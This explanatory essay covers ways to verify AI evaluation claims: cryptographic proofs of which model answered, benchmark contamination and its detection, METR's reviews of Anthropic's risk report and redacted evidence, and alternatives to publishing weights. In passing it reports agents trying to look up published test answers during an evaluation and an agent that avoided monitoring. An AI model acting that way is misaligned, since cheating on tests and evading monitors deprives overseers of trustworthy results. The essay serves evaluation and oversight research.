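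An identity check must link the files to the answers that users receive. Attestation provides this link if the service runs in an enclave. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, uses cryptographic proofs instead. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It can then supply a proof with each answer that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

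Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing.

A provider could prove only a sample of its answers. If outsiders picked one answer in 1,000 at random, after the provider had sent it, and demanded a proof, the extra computing would be about 7%. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

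FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer, is not ready for this use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that the system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while most services use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test with 192 ordinary answers, none of which matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. A proof about the weights also does not cover the filters around the model.

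### The cost of publishing a test

The simplest way to let others rerun a test is to publish the whole environment, including the questions, answers and scoring program. But developers collect training text from the web, so the answers may end up in the next model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

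Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by training models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test section of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Scores barely rose with ten copies or fewer but jumped almost to the maximum at around 100.

The models had memorised the solutions. Rewording the problems or changing only the numbers cut scores to almost zero, the same as for clean models.

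Contamination affected the models before it showed up in their scores. The researchers also measured the loss, which is lower when a model finds the correct solutions more probable, and fitted it to the curve

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α describe how quickly more computing helps. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, and for clean training data it was about 3.59. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test did better than that. If the curve holds so far beyond the data, one leaked copy lowered the loss more than any amount of extra computing could have. Evaluators who rely on token probabilities should therefore worry about contamination that would hardly change a test score.

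The size of the effect in frontier models is hard to estimate. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. One test would be a far smaller share of a frontier model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and copies of a popular benchmark can spread across many websites.

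The experiment suggests that evaluators can detect contamination by rewording the questions or raising the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one unusual token can divert a model from a memorised solution.

Evaluators can also publish the code and some of the questions and keep the rest private. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones, contamination is a likely explanation. Outsiders can replicate the finding with their own questions, but they cannot rerun the private questions. Private questions also help when testing agents, since an agent with internet access may look up published answers during the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face.

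### Findings that rest on withheld evidence

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

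Readers don't know what happened in those examples or how typical they were, so they can't judge whether another expert would agree. They also have no test to rerun, because the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

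METR got better terms for a second review, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

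Such statements help readers decide how much to trust a conclusion, but don't let them test it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also make it easier to recognise evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the companies. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that companies' trade secrets and evaluators' limited time make full publication impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

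Publication can also do harm. A detailed account of how an agent avoided monitoring would help researchers, but it could also help attackers and might end up in the training data of later models. This is a good reason to withhold the technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold how often the failure happened or how serious it was.

### Substitutes for a public copy

Developers have several ways to make results easier to check without publishing the weights immediately:

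| Substitute | Rerunning | Replicating | Identity check | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived model version | Approximately | Yes, if prompts are enough | No | The developer, to leave the version unchanged |
| Signed record of a run | No, but readers can rescore the answers | No | Only if the live service provably has the same fingerprint | Whoever signed the record |
| Replay in an enclave | Yes | Only with methods the developer approves | Only if the live service also runs in an enclave | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the machine |
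| Second vetted team | Yes, with the original materials | Yes | No | The teams, and the developer that chose them |
| Delayed release | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Partly, using saved answers | The developer, to keep its promise |

Archiving a model takes only cheap storage, but keeping it online is expensive because it occupies GPUs that could serve paying customers. A developer could save money by bringing old versions back online for a week every few months, which would be enough for most reruns.

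A signed record contains the prompts, answers and settings of a run, along with a fingerprint of the weights. The recorder can chain the entries with hashes, as an enclave does with its layers of software, so later changes can be detected. The record does not show whether the developer did other runs and left them unreported. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which reported that one company had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still score about 4 points above the average. Developers could address this by listing every run publicly before it starts.

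Replay in an enclave goes further because an evaluator repeats the computation. The developer keeps an encrypted copy of the tested model, and the evaluator later runs it on the original prompts. Attestation confirms that the weights and software match the record. If the software gives the same output for any batch size and the replay uses the same type of GPU, the answers should match exactly, so any difference needs to be explained.

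A check by a second vetted team is the best substitute for public replication when the evidence is secret. If another group read the examples that Anthropic withheld and independently reached METR's conclusion, readers would have much more reason to believe it. The second team should write its own questions and scoring program, because two teams that share a faulty program will agree on the wrong answer. Each additional team increases the risk of a leak, though a team that only reads documents poses no direct risk to the weights.

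With delayed release, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights when it announces its results and releases the weights later, for instance once open-weight models are just as capable in every dangerous area. Anyone can then confirm that the files match the fingerprint and rerun the original tests. People who saved answers from the live service can also calculate how likely the released model is to produce them, which would probably reveal whether the developer had substituted a different model, even though exact wording varies. These checks come too late to influence the decision to deploy the model. But a developer that has published a fingerprint knows that outsiders will eventually be able to test its claims, so it has a reason to report them accurately from the start.
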